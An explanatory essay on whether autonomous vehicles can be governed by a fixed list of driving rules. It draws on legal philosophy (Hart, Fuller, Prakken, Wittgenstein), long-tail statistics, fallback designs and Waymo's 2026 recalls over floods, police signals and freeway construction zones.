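# Autonomous Vehicles, Commonsense Driving Norms and the Limits of Explicit Instructions

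## How an autonomous vehicle is told what to do

An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle whose software does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human ready to take over immediately. Engineers usually classify such vehicles on a scale set by SAE International, a standards body. The scale runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (the vehicle drives anywhere a person could). *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgement in simulated traffic, uses "autonomous vehicle" for levels 4 and 5 and notes that such vehicles already operate in some US cities. Those are level 4 vehicles, limited to certain places and conditions. Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning* that nobody sells a level 5 vehicle.

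The best-known operators are Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, and Apollo Go in China. In February, Waymo was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six US metropolitan areas, by its own count, as reported in Free Malaysia Today's *Waymo raises US$16bil to fuel global robotaxi expansion* (2026). By August its vehicles had covered more than 200 million miles without a driver, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road, is a different product. Companies disagree about whether it can develop into autonomous driving, and Waymo calls that route a "false summit", according to Lambert's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* (2026).

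People have to build driving behaviour into an AV's software, and much of the debate about AVs concerns how much of it they can write down in advance. A fixed instruction set is a finite list of explicit driving rules, written before the vehicle meets the situations they govern. Knowing where such a list would sit in the vehicle's system helps show what it could and couldn't do.

### One left turn

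Suppose an autonomous vehicle needs to turn left across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. The light is green but there is no arrow, so the vehicle has to give way. One car is coming the other way, and a pedestrian is standing at the crossing on the side street.

Perception comes first: software turns raw sensor readings into a description of the scene. Waymo uses several kinds of sensor, and the Japanese motoring site Response.jp (2026), in *グーグル「ウェイモ」、第6世代自動運転システムで完全自律走行を開始*, sets out the division of labour. Cameras pick up the colour of the traffic light and the content of road signs. Lidar, which measures distance with laser beams, builds a three-dimensional cloud of points, and at short range it is accurate to centimetres. Radar tracks the distance, speed and size of objects in any light or weather. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes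 into view. From all this the software computes a box around each vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, with a class, a size, an orientation and a position, plus distance and speed relative to the AV, as the Otago Daily Times (2024) explained. In the left turn, suppose that one box has the label "car" and is 90 metres away, approaching the junction at 15 metres a second, and that another has the label "pedestrian" and is standing still. (These numbers, and the ones below, are invented to make the arithmetic visible.)

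Prediction software then estimates where each box will be over the next few seconds. At a steady speed, the oncoming car would reach the junction in six seconds, but its driver may brake or turn, and the pedestrian may step out. The software therefore commonly produces several possible futures, with a probability for each. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, July 2015* (2016), from the company's time as Google's self-driving car project, described software that used subtle shifts in another vehicle's movement, as well as its indicator lights, to infer that its driver meant to change lanes.

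Planning selects a trajectory, which is a path together with a speed at every point along it. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* describes this formally as a cycle in which the system is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, arrives in a new state *s′*, and selects again. The sensors never capture the whole state, since a van may hide a motorcycle. A better model is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the planner works with probabilities over the states it might be in. For the left turn, the planner must decide whether the gap before the oncoming car is big enough. Traffic researchers call this gap acceptance, and Mcity, a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, has studied how human drivers do it at roundabouts and in left turns without a traffic signal. Its director, Henry Liu, counts it among the most important everyday decisions in what he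 calls "roadmanship".

Control, the last step, converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands and corrects for slopes, slippery patches and worn tyres. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the AV can revise a decision to go until it is in the path of the other car.

### Where an instruction can enter

The most obvious way to tell an AV what to do is to write a rule by hand. *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), a proposal for an AV that reasons from explicit commonsense knowledge, gives a simple example: if the traffic light is red, apply the brakes and stop. Mobileye, which makes driving systems, built a safety model on five such rules, listed in IAM's *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*. One applies directly to the left turn: right of way is given, not taken. An engineer could make that more definite by writing "start the turn only if the nearest oncoming vehicle is at least seven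 seconds away", so the AV would wait if that vehicle were six seconds away. Anyone can read such a rule, argue with it and check whether the vehicle followed it. But such rules depend on the systems that supply their inputs, so the red-light rule has no effect if perception has labelled the light green.

An instruction can also take the form of a cost. Here the engineer doesn't write down what to do. The planner generates many candidate trajectories, computes a score for how bad each one is, and selects the lowest. Suppose the AV needs four seconds to clear the junction, which leaves a margin of two seconds before the other car arrives, and suppose the cost is

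cost = 10 × (seconds by which the margin falls short of 3) + 1 × (seconds of waiting).

Going now carries a penalty of 10. If the next comfortable gap opens in eight seconds, waiting carries a penalty of 8, and the AV waits. If traffic is heavy and the next gap is twenty seconds away, the penalty for waiting is 20, and the AV goes. The program contains no rule to "go when traffic is heavy". That behaviour follows from the weights the engineer gave to margin and delay, and changing it would mean changing those weights, which would affect every other manoeuvre that uses them. Real planners have many more terms, and engineers often combine them with hard limits that the AV must not break, however much time it would save.

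Training data is the least visible way to tell a vehicle what to do. Engineers collect recordings of human left turns and adjust a model until its output resembles what the drivers did. The model's parameters come to reflect the gaps in traffic those drivers accepted, without anyone setting a seven-second threshold or a penalty for delay. People still exert control by choosing whose driving to record and which examples to throw out, but they can't point to a written instruction that made the vehicle go.

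More recently, Li et al. (2024), in *Driving Everywhere with Large Language Model Policy Adaptation*, used a language model to interpret the local driver's handbook and adapt the AV's motion plan to it, so that a vehicle developed in one place could drive under the rules of another. They report better results than the baseline planners on all their measures. *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* (2025) tested general-purpose models that handle both text and images on the kind of questions learner drivers face. It found that without special training, both their knowledge of the rules and their reasoning about them were limited. That finding is more than a year old and may be out of date, because models of this type change quickly.

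### Modular and end-to-end designs

The account of the left turn assumed a modular design, in which separate programs handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes on a result that an engineer can inspect. The Otago Daily Times described the labelled boxes as the foundation of the most widely adopted engineering approach, at least as of 2024. Most of the perception module, and often the prediction module, is a trained neural network rather than hand-written code. The design is still modular because engineers can read what each part passes to the next.

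In an end-to-end design, engineers train one system to go from sensor readings to a trajectory or to driving commands. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a philosophical paper on judgement in traffic, describes the training of such models as centred on behaviour cloning, which means copying what human drivers did. In a modular system, engineers can apply the rule about seven seconds directly, because there is a box labelled "car" with a number for its arrival time. A purely end-to-end network may have no such box. Its engineers can change the training data or add a separate checker that rejects bad trajectories, but the checker needs its own description of the scene, which brings back part of the modular design.

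The main operators are not easy to sort into these two camps. Tesla has presented its driver-assistance software as end to end since 2024. In late 2025, Waymo described a mixture in which it trains large parts of its system together but keeps an explicit layer of objects and lanes that other software can check. Both companies were describing their own software, which changes between releases, so their accounts don't establish what runs on the road in late 2026.

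A minority of researchers think the field has relied too heavily on learning of either kind. *AUTO-DISCERN* proposed keeping machine learning for tasks such as vision and using explicit reasoning for driving decisions. The same research group was still making this case in 2026, when Kimbrell and colleagues blamed over-reliance on machine learning for the absence of level 5 vehicles. That absence is weak evidence for their diagnosis, because nobody has built a level 5 vehicle using explicit reasoning either.

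### Operational design domain and fallback

Every operator prepares its vehicles for only some kinds of driving at a time. An AV's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to function, a definition Reed et al. (2021) take from SAE. It can cover roads, weather, speeds and hours of the day. Its most familiar part is the geofence, a map boundary that the vehicle doesn't cross.

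Limiting the domain reduces the number of instructions to write, since an AV that never drives in snow needs no rules for snow. Operators then widen the domain gradually. When Tennant, Neels and colleagues examined the rules of the road in *Code, Culture, and Concrete* (2021), Waymo's driverless taxis served part of Phoenix in good weather. The 2026 system's targets include severe winter conditions, according to Response.jp. People do the initial work of preparing for a new place. Before opening in Germany, Waymo planned to map the streets and run tests with specialist drivers at the wheel, according to AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026).

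A domain is itself a written list, and conditions can stop matching it in the middle of a journey, as when a street inside the geofence floods. A CTech article, which appears to come from Autobrains, a driving-software firm with an interest in the subject, cites two Waymo recalls in 2026 of about 3,800 vehicles each. One was because vehicles could continue into flooded roadways, and the other was because they could enter closed construction zones on freeways. It is easy to state that an AV doesn't drive through floods, but the software still has to recognise the flood.

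When an AV can't continue normally, it performs a fallback manoeuvre, which usually means slowing, pulling over or stopping. At level 3 of the SAE scale, the fallback is a person. The University of York's *1.2.1 Considering human/machine interactions* describes how the system asks the driver to take over when it reaches a limit, and the driver needs a reasonable time to do so. A level 4 vehicle can't rely on a person to take over, because it may be empty or carry only a sleeping passenger. Stopping immediately isn't always the best fallback either. If a sensor fails halfway through a left turn, an immediate stop leaves the AV across the oncoming lane, so it is probably better to finish the turn and stop beyond the junction.

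### The claim

In remarks on their research, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors, who include engineers and a legal scholar, denied that engineers could write "an ideal set of instructions that is going to solve every problem". They described the alternative as "a more gradual process of integrating into this commonsense driving world". In their view, however long engineers work on the rules before launch, the vehicle will meet situations the rules don't settle, and it has to acquire the habits and expectations that human drivers already share. Their concern is ordinary driving. De Freitas had earlier argued in Anthony and De Freitas (2019), *Why the "trolley problem" is the wrong way to think about AVs*, that AVs are unlikely to face dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit.

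De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2021) observe in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles* that society presumes, "rightly or wrongly", that people have the common sense to behave ethically in situations beyond the standard driving test. They write that society does not presume the same of AVs, and probably should not. Common sense here means the everyday knowledge and judgement people use to handle driving situations that no test or manual covered.

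British road law relies heavily on drivers' own judgment. Tennant and colleagues trace compulsory driving tests to the Road Traffic Acts of 1930 and 1934, the first of which covered drivers of public service vehicles. The Highway Code appeared in 1931, and the transport minister's foreword called it "a code of good manners" for courteous and considerate people. Much of the Code still depends on those qualities. A country road may have a default speed limit, but under the Code drivers should go slower when the weather, the road or other people require it, and no figure is given. Parliament made careless driving an offence and left police and courts to interpret what counts as careless.

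*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test* stresses that such tests assess reasoning across a wide range of traffic conditions, not just memory. But any test is a sample, and an examiner can generalise from it only by knowing what sort of candidate is taking it. A seventeen-year-old who parks neatly and gives way correctly has also spent seventeen years among people, animals, weather and badly tied loads. The examiner doesn't check whether she understands that a man carrying one end of a sofa can't jump aside, because nearly everybody does. An AV could drive the same route equally well without that understanding, so a pass would be little evidence of it. Engineers have to build the understanding in, and somebody has to test for it separately. The presumption that a human who passes is competent is also generous, and Tennant and colleagues cite survey evidence that most drivers think themselves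 better than average.

De Freitas's sentence can bear three readings, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The coverage claim is that no list of rules covers every case. Waymo accepted something close to this in 2015, when it wrote that teaching a car to handle every possible situation was not feasible. A machine-learning researcher made the same point in an interview with Tennant and colleagues, noting that the driver's handbook contains nothing about people crossing the street on a skateboard. By contrast, researchers working with an AV developer called in 2019 for a Digital Highway Code, a "complete" set of traffic laws, codes and conventions in machine-readable form, which presupposes that something like completeness is achievable. The coverage claim also needs careful wording, because a single catch-all rule, "if no other rule applies, slow down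 and stop", gives every situation some kind of answer.

The quality claim is that no list covers every case *well*. In *Machines like Us*, Brachman and Levesque imagine a self-driving car that comes to a traffic light stuck on red and waits indefinitely. The rule about red lights fully covers this case, but a human driver would soon work out that the light had failed and find a way round. Assessing the quality claim requires a standard for "well", and people may disagree about that standard. A driver stuck behind the car will judge its waiting differently from a pedestrian who relies on red lights.

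The dispensability claim is that a system that has learned from enough human driving needs no list of written rules. It doesn't follow from either of the other claims, because a list with gaps may still be useful as a minimum standard for learned behaviour or as something a regulator can enforce. De Freitas and his co-authors don't make the claim either, since their 2021 paper treats testing for common sense as an integral part of testing on the road rules. Some enthusiasts for end-to-end driving come close to making it.

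## The argument that no fixed set of instructions covers all driving

The case for De Freitas's claim draws on an argument about rules in general, which lawyers and philosophers worked out long before anyone tried to automate a car. Applied to driving, it has three premises:

1. New kinds of road situation keep arriving, however many the authors of the list have already seen.
2. The words of a driving rule have open texture: they leave its application unsettled in cases its authors did not foresee.
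3. Adding a rule about how to apply the other rules doesn't close the gap, because somebody or something has to apply that rule too.

If all of this is right, every fixed set of instructions will eventually handle some case badly or not at all, so the argument mainly supports the quality claim.

### How often something new turns up

Engineers use the term "long tail" for the many kinds of road situation that are each rare but together common. Examples include a mattress sliding off a roof rack and a horse loose on a slip road.

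Statisticians can estimate how much of such a tail remains unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ events seen.

Suppose a test fleet logs 10,000 events in which a car had to do something other than follow its lane, and engineers sort them by kind. If 600 kinds occur exactly once, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is about 600 ÷ 10,000, or 6%. This is because each of those 600 events, and no others, would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999.

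The estimate assumes that the next event comes from the same source as the earlier ones, which stops being true when the fleet moves to another city. It also depends on how finely the engineers sort events. If they group mattresses and sofas under "large object in lane", the same log has fewer kinds that occur only once, and the estimate falls without any change on the road. The car may also handle a new kind of event correctly, since a car that brakes for sofas will probably brake for a mattress.

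How fast the tail shrinks depends on its shape. Under Zipf's law, a common assumption that comes from the study of word frequencies, the kind of event in rank *r* occurs in proportion to 1/*r*, so the tenth most common kind is a tenth as frequent as the most common. With a million kinds, rank *r* accounts for a share of (1/*r*) ÷ 14.39 of all events, where 14.39 is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000,000. The table shows the share of events that remain after engineers have dealt with the most common kinds. Its last column repeats the calculation for a steeper distribution, in which frequency falls as 1/*r*².

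| Kinds handled, commonest first | Events left over, 1/*r* | Events left over, 1/*r*² |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.0005% |

Under Zipf's law, each tenfold increase in the number of kinds of event that the instructions cover reduces the share of events left uncovered by the same 16 percentage points. In that hypothetical world, the chance that the next event is of a new kind also falls slowly with experience, from about 47% after 10,000 events to 15% after a million and a little under 3% after ten million. Under the steeper distribution, instructions for the first thousand kinds would cover almost all events.

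Both columns rest on assumed distributions, and published driving data don't show which is closer to the truth. No operator appears to have released a count of the kinds of driving situations its vehicles meet, with their frequencies. Researchers have released collections of rare cases, such as Waymo's *WOD-E2E* (2025), which contains 4,021 recorded segments of types that Waymo estimates make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. The dataset confirms that rare situations exist and that a large fleet meets them regularly, but it can't show how much of all driving rare situations together make up.

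Even under the steeper distribution, part of the premise still holds at scale. If one event arose per mile, a leftover of 0.06% would come to about 120,000 events over Waymo's first 200 million driverless miles. New kinds of event also appear that no earlier log could have contained, as when hire scooters arrived on city streets. It therefore seems safe to say that a fleet of any size will keep meeting new kinds of event, but whether they make up a large share of driving is unknown.

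### Open texture

Even if the list mentioned every kind of situation, somebody would still have to match its words to things on the road. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard example in 1958 and returned to it in *The Concept of Law* (1961): a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly keeps out cars, but it is much less clear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart distinguished a core of settled meaning from a penumbra of doubtful cases. He argued that no drafter can get rid of the penumbra, because people can't foresee every combination of facts and their aims are therefore partly unformed too. A council that bans vehicles wants peace and quiet, but it may never have weighed that against a child's pleasure in a toy car. If it hasn't, whoever interprets the rule has to make that decision.

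Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied to Hart in the same year that even a rule's core cases depend on its purpose. He imagined people wanting to put a military truck, in working order, on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but it is doubtful that the rule was meant to exclude it. Fuller's point raises a problem for engineers that Hart's doesn't, because a system that identified every vehicle correctly would still wrongly prohibit the memorial.

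Traffic law is largely an easy case by comparison. Henry Prakken, who works on formal models of legal reasoning, went through Dutch traffic law article by article in *On the Problem of Making Autonomous Vehicles Conform to Traffic Law* (2017) to see what it would demand of an AV. He found it unusually tractable by the standards of his field, because the road is a fairly simple and closed world, drivers need precise rules to coordinate, and the body of law is small and seldom changes. He lists only a few open-textured terms in the detailed regulations. Drivers must keep right "as much as possible", which he takes to mean as far right as is reasonable in the traffic. They may use the motorway shoulder only in an emergency and may not make unnecessary noise.

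He also lists terms that people understand easily but a machine has to work out from sensor readings. For example, drivers must give way to persons who move with difficulty, and road users must not cut across a motorised funeral procession. This is a problem of perception more than of meaning, and the article's account of the technology is dated. It relies on a 2014 report that Google's car detected pedestrians as moving columns of pixels and so couldn't have spotted a police officer waving at traffic. Current systems can recognise an officer's signal to stop, as one of Waymo's did in a case described below.

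The serious open-endedness in Dutch traffic law comes from one provision, Article 5 of the Road Traffic Act, which forbids anyone to behave in a way that causes or may cause danger on the road, or that impedes or may impede traffic. According to Prakken, it covers dangerous behaviour that no specific rule forbids, and it is also an unstated exception to every specific rule, so a driver must depart from a rule whenever following it would create danger or obstruction. The other rules are therefore only as clear as this exception. "Keep right" is fairly clear by itself, but in effect it means "keep right unless that would be dangerous or would hold people up".

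Article 5 also prevents designers from dealing with its vagueness by making the car very cautious, because too much caution can obstruct traffic. Prakken cites a Google car that California police stopped for driving too slowly. It was travelling at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone, with a long queue behind it, because Google had capped its speed at 25 mph for safety. California prohibits driving slowly enough to impede "the normal and reasonable movement of traffic", and in Prakken's view the same conduct would breach Article 5 in the Netherlands.

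Dutch liability law is also hard to turn into fixed instructions. When a motor vehicle injures a pedestrian or cyclist, its owner is liable unless he can prove force majeure, which the courts very seldom accept. They expect drivers to anticipate other people's mistakes. One court remarked that it isn't unusual for cyclists in a large city like Amsterdam to ride in the dark without a light. The practical instruction for a driver is something like "avoid collisions at all reasonable cost", but Prakken found the case law too varied to yield clear rules about which costs are unreasonable. He also doubted that software could learn this from past judgments, because that would require many decided cases, a stable set of relevant factors and little inconsistency.

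Prakken's solution deserves more attention from people who cite open texture against rules. An AV doesn't need the full legal meaning of a term, only a policy for complying with it, which can be cruder. Dutch drivers must stop at a yellow light unless they are so close that stopping is not reasonably possible. To use illustrative numbers, an engineer could choose a comfortable braking rate of 3 metres per second squared, calculate that a car at 50 km/h needs about 32 metres to stop, and have the AV stop whenever the line is farther away than that. This policy would keep the AV within the law on most days, though 32 metres isn't what "reasonably possible" means and would be the wrong figure on ice or with a lorry close behind. Prakken suggests that industry and government could agree on such policies, perhaps with help from insurers. He expects the method to be harder to apply to Article 5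 and the liability rules, where most of the open texture is.

### Rules for applying rules

An obvious repair is to write further instructions about when the first ones apply. Prakken shows how this works with the duty to keep right, and the technique is sound as far as it goes. In slightly simplified form:

- IF driving on a public road AND there is no exception, THEN keep to the rightmost lane.
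- There is an exception IF AND ONLY IF there is a traffic jam on a motorway, OR an authorised official directs otherwise, OR … (other exceptions).

The dots are in Prakken's original. Logicians have well-understood ways to represent exceptions and priorities, and these resolve most conflicts between known rules. But they can't identify a case that calls for an exception nobody has entered yet. Adding "or whenever keeping right would be unreasonable" would complete the list, but the whole problem would remain, because the vehicle would still have to determine what counts as unreasonable.

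Ludwig Wittgenstein argued in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that any course of action can be made to accord with a rule under some interpretation. If following a rule always required an interpretation, that interpretation would need another, and so on without end. He concluded that people must have some way of grasping a rule that is *not* an interpretation, which they acquire through training and shared practice. Tennant and colleagues apply this to driving, where they say "rules underdetermine action". They also cite the literary and legal theorist Stanley Fish, who argued in 1984 that no set of rules could be explicit enough for every situation in a field of practice, and that people interpret rules with tacit knowledge. Tennant and colleagues add that learning to drive partly means growing into a culture.

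A collision in May 2026 shows how ordinary such tacit knowledge can be. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on Waymo's recall filings of November, describes a robotaxi at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic by hand. The software recognised the signal to stop, and the car halted at the line. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. When the junction ahead cleared, the car set off, although the officer hadn't waved it on, and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that its software hadn't kept applying the officer's instruction while the officer was out of view.

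Every human driver takes for granted that a signal to stop still applies after a van passes in front of the person who gave it, and hardly anyone would think to write that down. (An earlier recall also concerned how long a signal lasts. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped for a school bus but set off again before it had finished signalling.) Engineers can usually close a gap like this once somebody notices it, and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo completed its update on 6 November. The regress doesn't prevent such fixes, but it gives a reason to expect another gap of the same type that nobody has noticed yet.

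It also doesn't leave a computer stuck, because a program executes its code without interpreting it, and something happens every time. The result may still differ from what the people who wrote the rule would have wanted. The code can't settle whether it does, since the question is whether the code itself matches what they wanted.

Economists have studied a version of this problem in contract theory. A complete contract would specify what each party must do in every possible situation, but real contracts always leave gaps. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield treat the objective that designers give an AI system as an incomplete contract. In one of their examples, a robot is rewarded for carrying boxes across a room, and then someone puts a vase in its path. A human worker would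 walk around the vase even though the contract doesn't mention it, because the worker relies on law and social norms to fill in what the contract leaves out. The robot has only the stated reward, so it knocks the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should stop hoping for a complete objective and try to build systems that can use law and social norms to fill the gaps, much as De Freitas wants AVs to join a "commonsense driving world".

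The comparison with contracts is a good one. When staff "work to rule" in a labour dispute, they do exactly what their contracts require, and as Tennant and colleagues recall, the resulting slowdown shows how much the organisation had relied on informal improvisation. But the comparison has a weak point. Contracts are incomplete partly because clauses cost money to negotiate and most would never matter. A company that runs thousands of identical vehicles can spread the cost of one more clause over all of them, so its list should be far longer than any contract between two people. The list will still have gaps, and the company can't leave them for a court to settle afterwards, as contracts do. A computer scientist at a self-driving company complained to Tennant and colleagues about this habit of the law: "you cannot work like this in a robotic car. Tell me in advance!"

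### Can general rules do the work?

One objection to the argument so far is that infinitely many cases don't require infinitely many rules. For example, a child can learn one short procedure for adding any two whole numbers, even though there are infinitely many of them.

This is correct, and driving has rules of that type. Under Article 19 of the Dutch regulations, a driver must always be able to stop within the distance he can see to be clear. As a formula, a car with speed *v*, reaction time *t* and braking rate *b* complies if

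*v* × *t* + *v*² ÷ (2 × *b*) ≤ distance seen to be clear.

A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within a clear view of 15 metres if it travels at no more than 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h. The same calculation works for fog, the brow of a hill, a bend between hedges and a parked removal van, so nobody had to foresee these cases when writing the rule. Prakken, who is cautious about most of what AVs could do in 2017, thought they could follow this rule.

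So the long tail of rare events is a poor guide to how many instructions are needed. A single rule may cover a million kinds of obstruction, and to that extent the table of leftover events exaggerates the difficulty. But applying the rule still requires deciding whether the road is "clear". A drifting plastic bag or a patch of steam from a manhole doesn't make a road unclear, while a sheet of water may, depending on its depth. Working out the distance to put into the formula therefore takes a good deal of judgement.

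General rules are often vague. Article 5, the most general rule in Dutch traffic law, applies to everything but leaves nearly everything to be worked out. The stopping-distance rule, however, is both general and fairly exact. How many more rules like it exist is an engineering question that reflecting on the nature of rules cannot settle. There are probably fewer for situations where the right action depends on what other people expect, because the inputs there are not distances and speeds.

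### "When unsure, stop"

Another reply is to accept that the rules have gaps and add one instruction to cover them all, which is that the car should stop and wait for help if no rule clearly applies. An unsolved case then causes a delay, which is better than a crash.

An instruction for what to do "when unsure" works only if the software detects its own uncertainty. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix, one on 11 April and five on 19 April, in which Waymo vehicles failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Software that has classified a closed ramp as open has no uncertainty to act on. The instruction therefore misses the cases that a system doesn't flag as difficult, including some of the worst.

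A flood in San Antonio the next day shows that detection isn't enough either. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an unoccupied Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that it classed as potentially untraversable, slowed down and drove on. WSOC-TV's *Recall alert* (2026), citing the local newspaper, adds that the floodwater carried the car into Salado Creek and that crews recovered it four days later. Another empty Waymo had been pulled from high water in the city on 4 April. The defect, according to Waymo, was that its vehicles "may slow but not stop" on faster roads, and here an instruction to stop would very likely have saved the car. But an AV can't stop for every sheet of water in a rainstorm without becoming an obstacle itself. An instruction to stop for "untraversable" water doesn't specify how much doubt about depth is too much, so somebody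 still has to decide that.

The instruction also assumes that stopping does no harm. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo's robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to International Business Times UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* Waymo's account, published a few days later, said that its software already had a rule for dark signals, which was to treat them as four-way stops, and that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. In some cases, however, the software sends a request to a human for confirmation before it proceeds. The outage produced so many requests that a backlog built up, and some vehicles waited for an answer on already congested streets. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation step out of caution when its fleet was smaller.

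The confirmation step was a version of "when unsure, stop", which was sensible for each car on its own but caused trouble when many cars followed it at once. Human drivers also hesitate at dark signals, but they don't all refer the question to the same office. An instruction written for one vehicle can have quite different effects in a fleet, and a reader could not tell this from its wording. Waymo in effect added another instruction by giving its vehicles information about power cuts so that they could cross more decisively.

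Regulators have since made stopping in place insufficient in some emergencies. California rules introduced in 2026 let emergency officials declare temporary zones that AVs must avoid. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, any AV already inside must leave, so a vehicle whose last resort is to stop where it is can't comply.

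A fallback manoeuvre still reduces the harm from gaps in the list, and putting an AV on the road without one would be reckless. But it can't complete the list, because deciding where, when and for how long to stop takes as much judgement as the cases it was supposed to handle.

### A smaller domain and a shorter list

De Freitas spoke of "every problem", but no company offers to solve them all. An operator chooses an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its vehicles are designed to drive. In California, it has to identify that domain when it applies to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for a permit, according to a letter about Waymo from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026). Perhaps no list covers all driving, but one could still cover driving in Phoenix on dry days.

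This must be right at the extreme, since a shuttle on a fenced track with no other traffic needs very few rules. Waymo also used the method after the San Antonio flood. On the day of the event, it used weather-related controls and map changes as an interim measure to exclude more conditions with an elevated risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions evidently took less time than getting the software to judge water well, since the final remedy was still under development when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May. The regulator required Waymo to describe that remedy in an amended report.

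Yet somebody has to define the domain's boundary, and the vehicle has to stay inside it. "Places and times with an elevated risk of flooding" depends on a forecast, which can be wrong about one street. Narrowing the domain can even create a hard case. In April 2024 a Waymo on its way to its San Francisco depot came to a closed road. The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024) reported the company's explanation that the car couldn't reroute because its only other path was a freeway, and at that time Waymo used Bay Area freeways only with a human driver. A driver allowed on the freeway could have taken it. Instead, the car pulled over in an area blocked off by cones. Other vehicles, including five more Waymos, followed it into the closure, and it took half an hour to clear the lanes.

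The method's longest trial in 2026 involved freeway construction zones. After the April events in Phoenix, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had put mitigations in place. On 18 May seven of its vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's filing, the cause may have been failure to recognise the construction zone, "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. The company restricted freeway driving again, decided on a recall on 8 June, began updating the software on 16 June and started resuming freeway operations on 25 June.

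The problem came back in the autumn. According to Tiền Phong's summary of the November filings, Waymo vehicles entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymos drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic the next day. Waymo adjusted its operating scope on 6 November, but three more vehicles entered a coned-off work zone on 9 November. On 11 November the California DMV barred the company's driverless vehicles from every freeway in the state. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* quotes the DMV's finding of "an imminent hazard to public safety" and notes that the incidents followed both an earlier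 restriction and corrective actions. Waymo then halted freeway operations across the United States and filed another recall.

This history supports only limited conclusions. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. At the half a million trips a week that it claimed in May, eleven entries in forty days come to about one in 260,000 trips, although the rate per freeway trip must be higher because many trips never used a freeway. Waymo's software is also partly trained, so its failures don't directly test a handwritten list. Any engineer would include roadworks and heavy rain among the first things to expect, so these recalls provide little evidence about whether new kinds of situation keep arriving. They are better evidence that a familiar situation already on the list can still come in versions that the system handles badly, and that a repair can leave some of those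 versions unfixed.

The reply from restricted domains succeeds, but restrictions make a taxi service less useful, by an amount that depends on the domain. An operator can always limit its cars to conditions its instructions cover, and after the ban Waymo was still driving as normal on California's surface streets. But ordinary city streets can't be closed off from weather, police officers or roadworks, so a domain broad enough for a useful taxi service will contain some cases that the instructions don't settle.

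### A trained network is fixed too

The last objection is that the argument would also rule out neural networks and human drivers. Engineers who give up on written rules usually turn to neural networks, but a network at release is a finite list of numbers, fixed before it is used on the road. If no fixed set of instructions can cover all driving, no fixed set of weights can either. Human brains are also finite, so the same reasoning would wrongly imply that people can't drive.

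This is partly right, because the premise about new kinds of situation applies to training data just as it does to a rule-writer's experience. If 6% of events are of kinds missing from the recordings, the network has not been trained on them, and whether it responds sensibly depends on how well it generalises.

Written rules and trained networks differ in how much they depend on words. A written rule about construction zones has to state in advance what counts as one. A network trained on thousands of recorded construction zones can learn a boundary that nobody could put into words, and in a case that nobody described, its classification may well be closer to the one people would make. This gives training a real but partial advantage in handling open texture, because people still rely on words when they choose and label the examples. Whoever labels a recording "construction zone" has to decide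 whether two cones and a parked van amount to one. Prakken thought that for very advanced systems, such as robots in daily life, training might amount to solving the whole problem of common sense in AI, but that it might be more realistic for more modest systems. He left open where AVs fall between the two.

The example of human drivers doesn't show that a fixed program could be enough, because people learn from experience. A driver who misjudges a flooded dip in the road drives differently the next time it rains. De Freitas's alternative to the ideal list was "a more gradual process", which suggests that the important difference is between a system its makers finish before launch and one they keep revising, whether through written rules or training. AV companies already keep revising their systems. Each release is fixed, and the recalls of 2026 either replaced one release with another or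 narrowed the conditions in which the system could drive.

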